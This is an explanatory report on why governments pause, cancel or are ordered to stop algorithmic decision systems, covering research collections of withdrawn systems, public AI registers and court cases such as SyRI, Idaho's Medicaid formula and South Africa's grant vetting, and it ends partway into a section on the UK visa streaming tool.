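# Why Governments Retire Algorithmic Decision Systems and What Triggers Withdrawal

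## What does it mean for a government to retire an algorithmic decision system?

In the summer of 2025, Sweden's social insurance agency, Försäkringskassan, stopped using a machine-learning model that helped it choose which parents to check for benefit fraud. At the time, the national data-protection authority, IMY, was examining whether the agency handled personal data lawfully. IMY's decision, *Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen* (2025), closed the case that November because the processing IMY had meant to examine had ended, and no one ruled on whether the model was lawful.

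Governments use algorithmic decision systems for tasks such as flagging suspected fraud, scoring the risk that a child will suffer abuse, directing police patrols, grading exams and setting the hours of home care that a disabled person receives. *Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) found 61 systems that public bodies in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused, cancelled or banned. Retiring a system can mean different things. Some were never used beyond a trial, some ended under a court order, and others ended in one city while the vendor kept selling the same product to other cities.

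### What counts as an automated decision system

An automated decision system is software that makes, or helps an official make, a decision about a person or a place. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which applies to federal departments, defines the term in nearly the same way. It covers any technology that "either assists or replaces the judgment of human decision-makers", from hand-written rules to neural networks, so the term includes more than artificial intelligence.

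Algorithmic decision systems also include software that helps a person decide. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* distinguishes full automation, where the system makes the decision, from partial automation, where it gives an officer a score, a summary or a recommendation. The directive covers both, even when the officer makes the final decision.

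American federal policy defines risky systems more narrowly. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets rules for agencies' use of AI, reserves its "high-impact" label for AI that serves as a principal basis for a decision or action. According to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, agencies presumed 110 uses to be high-impact and then judged that they were not. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, told FedScoop that it can be very hard to say whether a program is the principal basis of a decision that a human also takes part in, and much easier to say whether the program is part of the process at all. Whether the program is part of the process is the more useful question for studying withdrawals, because a score can influence an outcome long before an official signs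 anything.

Three kinds of system recur, and they go wrong in different ways.

A fixed-rule system applies instructions that people wrote in advance. *Automated Decision Making* (2025), the Commonwealth Ombudsman's guidance for Australia's federal agencies, gives the example of a program that calculates a rate of payment from a formula in legislation. Canadian officials would exclude that program from their directive, because they leave out plain calculations and criteria that the law already fixes, such as a minimum age of 18. The Australian usage is safer, because a programmer can misread a formula, and the mistake then affects everyone to whom the formula applies.

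Data matching compares records about the same person from different sources. An agency might compare the income a claimant declared with the income an employer reported to the tax office, and treat a gap as a sign of overpayment. But the gap may arise because the records cover different periods or belong to two people with similar names. Redden and colleagues recount that matching systems in Australia and Michigan wrongly identified thousands of people as overpaid, and that the agencies left it to those people to prove otherwise.

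A risk score is a number that estimates how likely an event such as fraud or reoffending is, and an agency uses it to rank or select people. Analysts can build one by giving a program past cases with known outcomes. The program works out which combinations of characteristics went with which outcome, then assigns a number to each new case. Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model* reports that a high enough score in the Swedish system automatically set off an investigation. A person whom such a system flags wrongly is a false positive, and the system's precision is the share of flagged cases that are flagged correctly. If a model flags 1,000 claims and 200 are fraudulent, it has produced 800 false positives and its precision is 20 percent. Another risk of learning scores from past cases is that those cases reflect whom officials chose to investigate.

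### The people involved

An agency is legally responsible for the systems it uses, even when an outside company builds them, as the Commonwealth Ombudsman reminds Australian agencies. But the vendor often controls the code, so the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat requires departments that license proprietary software to keep every released version and retain the right to test it. An agency without this access may struggle to find out what is wrong with its own system.

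The caseworker sees the output and, in many partly automated systems, can override it, as social workers who screen calls about child abuse have done. The person affected by the decision usually sees much less. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Moharana and colleagues, 2024) studied 40 campaigns against algorithms in the public and private sectors, and found that consumer products were abandoned faster than systems that organisations used on people who might not know of them. Pittsburgh, for example, tried out a predictive policing program for more than a year before a public report revealed it.

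### Forms and stages of withdrawal

Withdrawal is the general term for an agency ceasing to use a system, by choice or under order. A pause is a withdrawal that the agency announces as temporary, though it can become permanent without a second decision. In the United States, a 2025 OMB memorandum told agencies to have a plan for suspending high-impact AI that performs badly until they bring it into compliance, and to stop using it altogether if they cannot properly mitigate the risks.

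Repair means changing a criticised system while keeping it in use, whereas substitution means replacing it with another automated system. The distinction can be unclear. When outside investigators found flaws in a model that several hundred US hospitals used to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, its developer, Epic, issued a second version that used completely different data and predicted a different target. Johnson and colleagues class this as repair, though one could as easily call it substitution under the old name. The Government of Canada has a workable rule for such cases. If a department upgrades a system's analytical capabilities or applies it to a different population, officials treat the result as a new system that needs a fresh impact assessment. Security patches and minor retraining do not make it a new system.

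Reversal is a withdrawal after which the task returns to a process that does not depend on an algorithmic decision system. British exam boards did this in 2020, when they rescinded grades that an algorithm had assigned and used teachers' assessments instead. A reversal requires a fallback process, with the staff, rules and records needed to do the work without the software. The exam boards could fall back on grades that teachers had already supplied. When courts in the United States struck down algorithms for allocating care, officials had no fallback ready and had to train human assessors quickly.

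A government can also abandon a system at different stages. Denmark dropped the Gladsaxe model, a child-welfare system, while it was still a proposal. The German state of Baden-Württemberg gave up PRECOBS, a predictive policing program, after a trial and an outside review. Arkansas withdrew its home-care algorithm after it was in full use. Somerville, Massachusetts, banned its employees from using facial recognition before they had begun.

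Much can be at stake even in a pilot. Oregon's pilot of a tool for predicting child maltreatment ran for four years, and the Government of Canada sensibly treats a pilot as live if its outputs contribute to decisions about real clients. A ban in advance is not strictly a withdrawal, since there is nothing to switch off. However, Redden and colleagues warn that police in some of the places they counted as banning facial recognition pre-emptively may already have tried it through outside suppliers.

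Researchers' findings depend on how they define retirement. Johnson and colleagues study "abandonment", which they limit to decisions to stop a system, or never build it, because of actual or potential harm. Redden and colleagues also include systems that agencies dropped because the systems did not work or because of procurement problems.

Official registers define retirement even more broadly. The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* lists "retired" as the last of six phases, after idea, design, development, pilot and production. In the United States, OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) applies the same word to any AI use that an agency listed the year before and has since stopped developing or using. Both a tool that tidied up meeting notes and a tool that scored people for fraud can count as retired. FedScoop reported that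 about 9 percent of the roughly 3,600 uses in the 2025 federal inventory were retired. The inventory does little to explain these retirements, because OMB asks agencies when a use began but not when or why it ended, and an agency may drop the entry after one year.

### Fault, trigger and stated reason

The question of why a system ended can have several correct answers, because it can refer to the underlying fault, the trigger or the stated reason. The underlying fault is what was wrong with the system, such as errors or the lack of a legal basis. The trigger is the event that directly precedes the decision to withdraw the system, such as a judgment or a newspaper story. The stated reason is the one the agency gives the public.

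In Arkansas, the fault was that the algorithm cut the home care of people with chronic disabilities, and no one in the state could explain why when one of them asked. A state court's decision to invalidate the algorithm triggered its withdrawal, three years after it was introduced. The legal grounds for a judgment may also differ from the complaint that began the case. Patients in Arkansas and Idaho had lost hours of help, but the courts found that the care algorithms broke laws on due process and administrative procedure. An agency that loses on procedure can, in principle, follow the right procedure and bring the same formula back.

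The trigger can be mistaken for the whole cause because it is usually the easiest of these to date. Redden and colleagues avoided this mistake by recording several factors for a case when several were at work. For instance, in almost every case where a government body had published a critical review, they also found critical press coverage, and it would be hard to say which had more influence.

An organisation's stated reasons are the weakest evidence of why it retired an algorithm. Johnson and colleagues found that relatively few organisations explained their decisions publicly. Those that did often cited harm, but the researchers suspect that other motives, such as financial projections, went unmentioned. In Försäkringskassan's case, journalists had alleged that its model wrongly singled out women and people with foreign backgrounds. The agency told Computer Weekly that it had stopped using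 the model to check it against the European Union's new AI rules. This may well be true, but it is equally possible that the agency preferred not to wait for the regulator's verdict, and the public record doesn't settle the matter.

### Who can stop a system

Several bodies can bring a system to an end, and their powers differ.

| Who | What they can do | Example | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agency | Pause, change or end its own use, for any reason | Oregon's human services department dropped its child-welfare screening tool | Johnson and colleagues |
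| A minister or central government | Refuse approval, tell an agency to stop, or set conditions for all agencies | New Zealand's government decided against predicting which children were at risk of abuse | Redden and colleagues |
| A legislature or city council | Ban a type of system, or limit what the law authorises | Somerville banned city employees' use of facial recognition | Johnson and colleagues |
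| A court | Rule a system unlawful, order an agency to stop, or award compensation | A Dutch court ruled against SyRI, a welfare-fraud system, on privacy grounds | Johnson and colleagues |
| A regulator | Inspect, publish findings and, in many countries, order an agency to stop processing personal data | Belgium's police-information supervisor sought a pause in facial recognition at an airport | Redden and colleagues |
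| The vendor | Stop selling or supporting the product | Clearview AI stopped offering facial recognition in Canada | Redden and colleagues |

An agency can stop using a system overnight, but a court has to wait for someone to sue. In the cases Johnson and colleagues studied, all the endings ordered by courts or regulators took significantly longer than the voluntary ones. They argue that an outright ban takes far less time and money than a lawsuit under existing law. That is probably true of the vote itself, but Redden and colleagues note that the city bans they counted followed years of campaigning.

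Legislatures also have a less visible form of control, because some automated decisions need their permission first. In Australia, OPC's *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026), written for officials who commission legislation from the government's drafting office, advises that a provision authorising automated decisions must specify which administrative actions it covers. The note also distinguishes decisions based on objective criteria from those that require judgement.

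A central order works only if agencies accept that it applies to them. US agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put safeguards on their high-impact AI or terminate it, and a few appear to have missed the date entirely, according to FedScoop's *OMB’s AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies*. Others reclassified systems so that they were no longer covered by the requirement and could stay in use.

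A vendor can withdraw a system from many agencies at once but seldom has a commercial reason to. Clearview announced its exit from Canada during a joint investigation by the country's privacy regulators. More often, an agency stops using a product that the vendor still sells to others. After Palo Alto and other cities dropped PredPol, a predictive policing program, public records showed that the company still had contracts with dozens more. Johnson and colleagues count a product as abandoned if at least one user has given it up, so their data include PredPol even though police elsewhere were still using it.

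## What do collections of withdrawn systems show about the reasons?

Three research teams have studied why collections of systems were abandoned, and their results differ, in large part because they used different sources. In public services, the most common factor was officials' doubt that a system worked. Records of AI controversies point mainly to ethical problems such as discrimination, while people who build AI mostly report technical problems.

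### Cancelled systems in public services

Redden and colleagues did their main research between February and September 2020, so their 61 cases leave out almost every system governments have withdrawn since. They asked researchers and civil society groups in several countries about cancelled systems they knew of, then searched news reports, government documents and organisations' websites for more. They studied 12 cases in more depth and interviewed 23 people.

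Of the 61 cases, 33 were in North America, and 32 concerned policing or law. Eighteen were bans or moratoriums in advance. In the other 43, agencies dropped three systems during development, nine after a pilot, and 31 (72 percent) after putting them into use. The share dropped after use is probably lower among withdrawals in general, because a project that an agency drops during development rarely makes the news.

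The factors that Redden and colleagues recorded overlap, with an average of about 2.4 per case:

| Factor | Cases (of 61) |
|---|---|
| Officials' or politicians' doubts about effectiveness | 31 |
| Civil society criticism or protest | 26 |
| Critical media investigation | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
| Official concern about privacy, fairness or bias | 13 |
| Critical government review | 12 |
| Political intervention | 8 |
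| Procurement or ownership problems | 6 |
| Other | 5 |
| Company stopped offering the system | 3 |

Effectiveness here means whether the system did what it was designed to do. This category is the closest to an agency's own account of its decision, and agencies may prefer it because admitting that software performed poorly is less embarrassing than admitting that it treated people unfairly. The figure for civil society criticism may also be somewhat high, because civil society groups supplied some of the cases and are most likely to remember the systems they campaigned against.

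Litigation was much rarer than it appears from the headline figure for "legal action". In nine of the 19 cases, a city council banned facial recognition or predictive policing, which could just as easily count as political intervention. The other ten cases make up about a sixth of the collection, and one of those involved a formal complaint by an information commissioner.

Most of the actual legal challenges also seem to have been about welfare. Redden and colleagues report that ten of the 19 legal-action cases concerned policing and law and six concerned welfare, but the nine council bans presumably account for nearly all of the policing cases. A likely reason is that a person whose benefits stop has a specific decision to contest, whereas someone in a heavily patrolled neighbourhood may never learn that software sent the police there.

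Of the 31 systems that agencies stopped after putting them into use, 17 had attracted critical media coverage and 18 had faced a government review or legal challenge, so at least four had both. Redden and colleagues conclude that withdrawal at this stage usually follows outside scrutiny. However, their collection contains only systems that ended. Many other systems may have received similar coverage and stayed in use, so we can't use these figures to estimate how likely a critical story is to end a system.

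### Campaigns that succeeded and failed

Johnson and colleagues partly fill that gap by including failed campaigns. Of the 40 campaigns they studied, 24 ended with the algorithm abandoned in at least one place, and the other 16 algorithms were still in use when they wrote. They found candidates through earlier research, three databases of AI incidents, and conversations with academics and activists. From these they chose cases in a range of fields with enough public documentation to build a timeline, and added cases until they found no new kinds of event. Because they selected cases this way, 24 out of 40 does not estimate how often campaigns succeed. Some of the campaigns concerned private systems, including chatbots and Twitter's image-cropping tool.

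From the timelines, Johnson and colleagues derived six phases:

- **Discovery:** People learn that a system exists, or that it causes harm. The New York Police Department's contract with Clearview AI escaped criticism for months because the public had no notice of it.
- **Diagnosis:** Critics gather evidence by testing the system's outputs or investigating how officials chose and designed it. In Missouri, legal aid groups and researchers worked with home-care nurses to estimate how a proposed algorithm would affect 1,200 patients.
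- **Dissemination:** Critics take their findings to a wider audience through the press, social media or public protest.
- **Dialogue:** The system's owner responds, whether in court, in a public statement or in an online argument. Some owners deny the problem and later retract the denial.
- **Decision:** The owner keeps the system as it is, repairs it or abandons it, or a court, regulator or legislature forces the owner to stop.
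- **Death:** The organisation moves away from the system, and the people it affected may seek redress.

The phases can repeat or occur in a different order, and some cases skip one or more. An agency may repair a system, face new criticism and only then give it up. Johnson and colleagues use the phases to describe past campaigns and warn critics against treating them as steps to follow. The phases also fit only withdrawals that follow public criticism. If an agency drops a system because its staff ignore the scores, there may be no public discovery and no critics to answer.

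In most of the 24 cases, the owner chose to abandon the system. Withdrawals that courts or regulators enforced were slower, and they often took several years and were expensive. In Idaho, lawyers for people who had lost home-care benefits spent 2,000 hours and more than $40,000 on expert advice to secure a settlement.

This comparison does not show that the courts caused all of the delay. An agency that gives way after the first complaint never reaches a judgment, so judges tend to see the agencies that resist longest. The voluntary group also includes the consumer products, which companies tend to abandon quickly. A fairer test would compare government systems that ended in court with those that agencies dropped by choice, but 24 cases spread across so many fields are too few for that.

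### Incident reports and practitioners' accounts

In *To Build or Not to Build?*, Chappidi and Singh (2026) looked for reasons that public campaigns might miss. They reviewed academic papers, journalism and industry reports, sorted the possible reasons for abandoning AI into six categories, and applied these to two sets of cases.

The first set came from the AIAAIC Repository, a crowdsourced record of incidents and controversies involving AI and algorithms, which had 2,109 entries in October 2025. The researchers searched for words such as "suspension" and "withdrawal" in the field that describes the developer's or user's response, and found 143 entries. They removed 52 that did not involve AI or were not real abandonments, for instance because the system later came back. Of the remaining 91 cases, 77 involved systems already in use.

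The second set comes from a survey of people who commission, design, build or monitor AI, recruited through professional networks. Twenty-eight eligible practitioners responded and described 12 abandoned projects, most of which ended before anyone used the system.

| Factor | Incident cases (of 91) | Practitioners' abandoned projects (of 12) |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical concerns, such as discrimination or privacy | 81 (89%) | 3 (25%) |
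| Feedback from users, experts, the public or others | 45 (49%) | 6 (50%) |
| Legal or regulatory concerns | 37 (41%) | 1 (8%) |
| Development problems, such as poor data or performance | 23 (25%) | 11 (92%) |
| Organisational problems, such as changing priorities | 10 (11%) | 8 (67%) |
| Lack of money, expertise or computing power | 4 (4%) | 6 (50%) |

The incident figures come from the paper's summary table. The paper's text gives slightly different figures, with 48 cases for feedback, 38 for legal concerns, 26 for development problems and 3 for organisational ones. Only the order of the last two rows depends on which version is right. The summary table also combines the 12 abandoned projects with five that went ahead although the practitioners thought the projects should have been stopped. The figures for the 12 alone come from the paper's list of individual projects.

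Ethical concerns dominate the incident cases largely because of how systems get into the repository. Contributors add systems that have caused harm or controversy, so a model whose only problem was its cost is unlikely to appear. They also rely on public reports, and a journalist can more easily document a wrongful accusation than an internal argument about a budget. Practitioners can see budget problems, missing data and managers losing interest, but they may have reasons to play down ethical problems in their own work, even in an anonymous survey.

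The two sets also differ in the stage at which projects ended. A model that was never used has had little chance to harm the public, and a model with very poor data may never reach use. Some of the contrast in the table would therefore remain even if both sets of informants were fully candid and well informed. The 12 projects are also a very small sample, and some had nothing to do with government. One was a chatbot for people applying to public assistance programs, but another was a tool for spotting fraudulent cryptocurrency users.

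The categories can also obscure a chain of causes. Among the incident cases, Chappidi and Singh describe an Italian algorithm for teachers' transfers whose builders lacked the necessary expertise. As a result, no one could properly evaluate the system, which led to its abandonment. That case fits under either resources or development problems.

For government systems, the truth probably lies between the two columns. Redden and colleagues also relied on public sources, yet doubts about effectiveness topped their list. If technical failure is that prominent in the cases outsiders know about, it is probably at least as common in the cases they don't know about.

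### What the collections miss

All three studies suffer from selection bias. An agency can let a contract lapse without telling anyone, and journalists and courts may not notice. Redden and colleagues acknowledge that their list may be incomplete, and say that part of their aim was to learn what the public could easily find out. Because outside pressure creates a public record, any collection built from public records will tend to exaggerate how often outside pressure was the reason for withdrawal.

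The collections are also not independent of each other. Johnson and colleagues searched the AIAAIC Repository, which Chappidi and Singh later sampled. Redden and colleagues and Johnson and colleagues both cover PredPol, the predictive policing program, and SyRI, the Dutch welfare-fraud system. When the studies agree, for example on the importance of the press, they are partly describing the same well-known cases.

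None of these collections can show how often governments withdraw systems, either. Chappidi and Singh note that fewer than 5 percent of the repository's entries involved abandonment, but that is a share of recorded controversies, and most systems never cause one. Calculating a rate would require a list of all systems in use at the start of a period and a record of which had been withdrawn by the end.

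### Public registers

Government registers of algorithms could supply such a list, and the US federal inventory comes closest. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a version rebuilt from the government's data file, lists 3,611 uses for 2025. Of these, 1,479 were in development or procurement, 440 were pilots, 1,040 were in operation, 314 were retired, and 338 had no stage recorded.

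The 314 retirements equal about 15 percent of the previous year's inventory, which PYMNTS's *Washington Is Putting AI to Work Across Federal Agencies* puts at 2,133 uses. Dividing by the 2025 total would understate how quickly agencies retire systems, because that total includes many new entries.

This is a rough estimate. The 2024 total already included some retired uses, so the share of live projects that ended could be higher. But many of the 314 may never have gone into operation. Agencies may also remove entries that no longer meet the reporting criteria, and OMB now lets them report 20 common kinds of AI use, such as sorting email or drafting documents, collectively. An entry can therefore disappear from the main list while the software is still running.

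Tracking individual systems from one year to the next is harder still. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) matched entries by agency and name because some agencies do not give their uses a consistent identifier. It could match just over 1,000 uses between 2024 and 2025, about half of the 2024 list. Agencies probably renamed or merged many of the others, but they may have ended some without marking them as retired.

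The share of AI uses retired also varies widely between agencies. Nextgov's *VA’s latest AI inventory includes new suicide, EHR-focused use cases* (2026) reports that the Department of Veterans Affairs retired 72 uses from its 2024 inventory. The department had listed 229 that year, according to the trade publication MeriTalk, so it retired nearly a third, compared with about 13 percent for the rest of the government.

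A third is a lot for one year, and the reasons are unclear. A spokesperson told Military Times that the department discontinues any high-impact use that it cannot bring into compliance with federal rules, but did not say how many of the 72 ended for that reason. The department may have stopped using dozens of risky tools, or it may have cleared out a backlog of stalled experiments.

Registers also miss systems that are in use. The US inventory leaves out the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15 of the 20 early agency inventories it examined. The journalist Khari Johnson (2026) found in *California admits using high-risk AI* that California's state agencies reported no high-risk automated systems one year and six the next. Some of the six had been in use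 all along. A withdrawal rate based on the first report would have been meaningless, because that report listed no systems.

The Netherlands' national Algorithm Register covers at least 802 algorithms. Each entry can show a status such as "In use", so the register could in principle record withdrawals too. But it is incomplete. In 2025 the Dutch government acknowledged parliament's concern about how slowly officials were filling it, and said that several ministries had promised to register their high-risk AI systems by the end of the year.

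Entries can also disappear. In July 2026, EPIC's *A US agency listed an AI immigration tool online* (2026) highlighted a Christian Science Monitor report that a federal agency's public listing had disappeared after the newspaper asked about it. The same month, the Department of Homeland Security removed its entry for AskTSA, an assistant for customer-service staff in use since December 2024. According to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers*, the department gave no justification. An outsider cannot tell from a missing entry whether the agency has stopped using the software or only stopped disclosing it. Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) argue in *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* that the department has failed to meet even the Trump administration's minimal transparency standards.

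Even so, registers can reveal withdrawals that might otherwise go unnoticed. In the same update, the department marked as retired the "Hurricane Score", which Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had used since February 2019. It rated people with pending immigration cases from one to five by how likely they were to abscond. Fortune (2024) reported that the calculation used factors such as past violations and whether the person had a travel document, and that officers considered the score when making decisions about the person's case. By the end of 2024, the department had already shut down a tool that looked for fraud in asylum applications but had kept the Hurricane Score, according to the policy website Tech Policy Press.

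ICE's reasons for giving up the score after seven years are also unclear. Valerie Wirtschafter, a Brookings researcher, told FedScoop she guessed that it had not helped the agency as intended. Another possible reason is the April 2026 deadline for safeguards on high-impact AI, since the retirement appeared in the first update after it. Immigrant-rights groups had also been pressing the department for information about the score. Any of these could have been the trigger, so a researcher coding the case from the public record would have to leave the reason blank.

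## On what grounds have courts stopped these systems?

Registers often omit the reason a system was retired, but judges have to explain their rulings. Their reasons can be narrower than the complaint that started the case, as in the home-care cases in Arkansas and Idaho. Those reasons also determine what an agency has to change before it can use similar software again.

### Privacy and proportionality

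SyRI, the Dutch welfare-fraud system, combined records that different public bodies held about the same people. The law allowed 17 categories of data, including work, tax, property and housing records. One agency linked the files and replaced names with codes. The software then compared the records with a list of risk indicators, such as a bank balance that had grown very quickly in a year. Each indicator was worth points, with rarer ones worth more, and a total above a preset threshold counted as a potential hit. Analysts at the labour inspectorate checked the hits and reported some people as worth investigating. A report could stay on file for two years, and no one had to tell the person about it.

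A coalition of civil rights and privacy groups, joined by two writers, sued the Dutch state in March 2018, and the country's largest trade union federation later took their side. They relied mainly on Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which lets a state interfere with private life only if the interference has a basis in law, serves a listed legitimate aim, and is necessary in a democratic society. The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020) examines each of these conditions.

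Both sides agreed that SyRI interfered with private life, so the judges first asked how serious the interference was. The state said the software was a simple decision tree, but the judges could not check this because the state had kept the risk model secret to stop people from adjusting their behaviour to it. The judges assumed in the state's favour that SyRI was not using deep learning, but noted that the law would have allowed it to. They also found that a risk report had a significant effect on a person's private life even if no investigation followed.

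The judges did not decide whether the legislation was clear enough to be a proper legal basis, but they sided with the state on the system's aim. The claimants had argued that SyRI's projects had produced nothing useful. The court held that welfare fraud was costly enough to create a "pressing social need", and that the state did not have to prove in advance that the tool worked. *Landmark judgment from Netherlands on digital welfare states*, an OpenGlobalRights commentary, called this part of the ruling "somewhat disappointing".

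SyRI failed at the last step, which weighed fighting fraud against intruding on private life. The main problem was secrecy. People could not defend themselves against a risk report without knowing what had produced it. A judge also could not tell whether the model was singling people out for being poor or having an immigrant background, which was a real danger because the government had used SyRI only in what it called problem districts. The other problem was the quantity of data. Each participating body decided whether its own records were necessary, and no independent body reviewed the combined data beforehand.

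The court ruled that the provisions authorising SyRI had no binding effect on the claimant organisations and the people they represented. This order was narrower than the "immediate halt" to the tool that the United Nations described in Scoop's *Landmark ruling by Dutch court stops govt spying attempts* (2020). The judges left in place the agencies' general power to share data about fraud. They refused to make the state disclose its risk models or destroy the data it had collected, and said that using risk profiles does not in itself breach Article 8. The government did not appeal and gave up SyRI, though parliament later passed a broader law on sharing data between agencies.

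### Due process

American challenges have relied more on due process, the constitutional rule that a government must follow a fair procedure before it takes away someone's property. Property here includes benefits a person already receives and some public jobs. Courts decide how much procedure is enough by weighing what the person stands to lose, the risk of error and how far extra safeguards would reduce it, and the burden of those safeguards on the government.

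Idaho's Medicaid program, which provides public health insurance for people on low incomes, pays for adults with developmental disabilities to live in the community instead of in institutions. In 2011 the state cut many of these adults' budgets. When they asked why, officials called the formula a trade secret, according to *K.W. v. Armstrong*, a case summary by the ACLU of Idaho, the civil liberties group that sued in January 2012. Sixteen plaintiffs eventually represented the roughly 3,600 adults in the disability program.

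Judge B. Lynn Winmill of the US District Court for the District of Idaho explained the budget formula in *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016). An assessor visited each person, ticked boxes on a six-page form about needs such as feeding and toileting, and typed the answers into a computer. The program began with a fixed sum and added or subtracted an amount for each answer. One woman's budget started at $24,476.75. The program subtracted $3,190.68 for her age, added $8,881.87 for her living situation, and then made further adjustments.

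These amounts came from very poor data. The state's analysts began with 3,512 records and used only 733. They had to discard many of the rest, including records whose Medicaid numbers matched nobody and one that gave a person a budget of $24 million. State officials estimated that the tool would give up to 10 or 15 percent of people too little money, but they had never checked how many. The state also abolished a step in which staff reconsidered budgets, which had led to increases in 62 percent of cases.

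Without that step, people had to appeal, which was hard. Managers raised budgets only for reasons of "health and safety", which no one had defined, and did not explain their refusals. Participants could look at the booklet behind the assessment scores but could not use it at a hearing, because the publisher wanted it kept confidential. Almost 39 percent of participants had no legal guardian or conservator, and the state paid no one specifically to help them appeal.

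Winmill held in March 2016 that the tool violated due process because it was so unreliable that it arbitrarily deprived people of their benefits. But he did not ban it, writing, "The Court is not requiring perfection here." He told the state to work with the plaintiffs' lawyers on a plan to improve the tool and test it regularly, define "health and safety" in writing, and make sure that everyone had a competent person to help with an appeal.

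A court also decided a dispute over teachers' jobs in Houston, Texas, on due process grounds. The school district used EVAAS, a statistical model sold by the software company SAS, to estimate how much each teacher had improved pupils' test results. The model compared pupils' results with predictions based on their earlier scores. The district treated a low rating as grounds for dismissal. The Houston Federation of Teachers, a union, and several of its members sued in 2014. SAS kept its code secret, and the district did not check the ratings itself.

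In May 2017 a federal magistrate judge allowed the due process claim to go to trial because teachers had no meaningful way to check that their ratings were correct. He rejected the union's other constitutional claims, including the argument that the ratings were too inaccurate to be a rational basis for decisions. To respect both sides' rights, he suggested that SAS could keep its trade secrets, but that a district should not dismiss people because of ratings it could not explain. The parties settled that October, and the district agreed not to use such ratings to dismiss teachers as long as the teachers could not verify them.

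In Idaho, the judge treated errors in the data as part of the constitutional violation, whereas in Houston the union won only on the ground that teachers could not check their ratings. The Houston approach is easier for plaintiffs, since they do not have to prove that a secret model is wrong. But the violation is also easier for an agency to fix, because disclosure would be enough even if the ratings remained inaccurate.

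### Rule-making and legislative authority

A system can also fail in court because officials adopted it improperly, even if it works well. In Arkansas, nurses used to decide how many hours of help a disabled Medicaid recipient needed with tasks such as dressing and bathing. The state replaced their judgement with an algorithm called Resource Utilization Groups, or RUGs. Seven recipients sued in January 2017. According to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), they alleged that the change had cut their hours by an average of 43 percent.

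But the lawsuit was about notice. The plaintiffs argued that officials had not given the public enough detail about RUGs while adopting the rule that authorised it, according to the Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Court Ordered Information*. Within two weeks, Judge Wendell Griffen temporarily stopped the state from reassessing the seven plaintiffs and cutting their hours under RUGs. The Supreme Court of Arkansas upheld that order in *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017). In May 2018, Griffen ruled for the plaintiffs and barred the state from using the algorithm for anyone until it had properly enacted a rule.

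Because they argued about notice, the lawyers did not need to show that a 43 percent cut was too large or that a nurse would have made better decisions. Griffen could decide the case by looking at what the state had published, and his final order protected every recipient. But because his ruling rested on notice, it did not establish that the algorithm was a bad one.

Poland's Constitutional Tribunal relied on a related ground, that a minister had made rules only parliament could make. From 2014, Polish job centres asked unemployed people standard questions, and software used the answers to sort them into three profiles. The profile largely determined what help a person could receive, and the third group, rated furthest from finding work, was offered the least. The country's Commissioner for Human Rights, an independent official who can challenge legislation, took the system to the tribunal.

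Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled in June 2018 that a statute, not a ministerial regulation, had to specify what personal data job centres could use for profiling. It gave the government a year before the existing provision would lapse. Parliament could have listed the data in a statute, but it abolished profiling in 2019, by which time many job centres had told the ministry that the profiles were of little use. In a 2019 court case, Australia's government conceded a more basic lack of legal authority for Robodebt, its system for calculating welfare debts from averaged annual income.

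### South Africa's unfinished case

A much larger case is still open in South Africa. The Social Relief of Distress grant, worth R370 (about US$23) a month, began in May 2020 as pandemic relief for people with little or no income. The legal scholar Mark Gaffley explains the vetting in Wits University's *Governments shouldn't rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026). In April 2022, new regulations made applications online-only and often treated the automated result as final. Software searched government databases and checked applicants' bank accounts for income. Any deposit could count as income, including a loan or money held for someone else. Rejected applicants could appeal only online.

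Gaffley reports that the number of people receiving the grant fell from 16 million at the beginning to 5.6 million in 2022, and attributes the fall to the new application process. This explanation is probably too simple, because the regulations also set an income threshold, which would have excluded some people no matter how officials checked their incomes.

The Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and #PayTheGrants, a campaign group, went to court in July 2023, supporting their case with sworn statements from 79 applicants. In *Institute for Economic Justice v Minister of Social Development* (2025), Judge Leonard Twala of the High Court of South Africa declared several of the regulations unconstitutional and invalid, including those that authorised the automated bank and database checks. Gaffley writes that the judge found violations of the rights to equality and social security,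 so the ruling concerned who was wrongly excluded as well as the procedure.

Twala's order also went well beyond software. Damons (2026) reports in *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* that he told the government to accept applications in person, increase the grant over time, and raise the income threshold as living costs rise. The government has warned that the order could cost up to R139 billion a year, according to allAfrica's *Judges Grill Treasury On SRD Grant*. An agency might accept a ruling that required only better checks on bank deposits, but this one would require a much larger budget.

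In March 2025, Twala gave the government permission to appeal. At the Supreme Court of Appeal hearing on 25 August 2026, the judges questioned whether the government's kiosks and other help were enough for people without phones, internet access or digital skills. The court had not ruled by 25 November.

The system has kept running in the meantime because South African law normally suspends a court order while it is under appeal, so the regulations still determine who gets the grant. The Institute for Economic Justice complained in *SRD appeal hearing set for 25 August* (2026) that millions of poor adults were still arbitrarily excluded. Damons reports that about 8 million people currently receive the grant and that the government has extended it to March 2028.

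The appeal is also delaying a possible replacement. Social development officials have drafted a permanent policy of basic income support, but the National Treasury insisted they wait for the judgment before seeking further approval. If the government loses, the officials may have to revise the policy. They still hope to submit it to Cabinet by the end of March 2027, although the Treasury doubts the country can afford it in the long run.

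### Withdrawal before a hearing

A government can also stop using a system before a court rules on it. The UK's Home Office, which runs immigration, had used a "streaming tool" since 2015 to rate visa applications green, amber or red. Nationality was one factor, and officials kept a list of nationalities they considered high-risk. Applications rated red received more scrutiny and were more likely to be refused.

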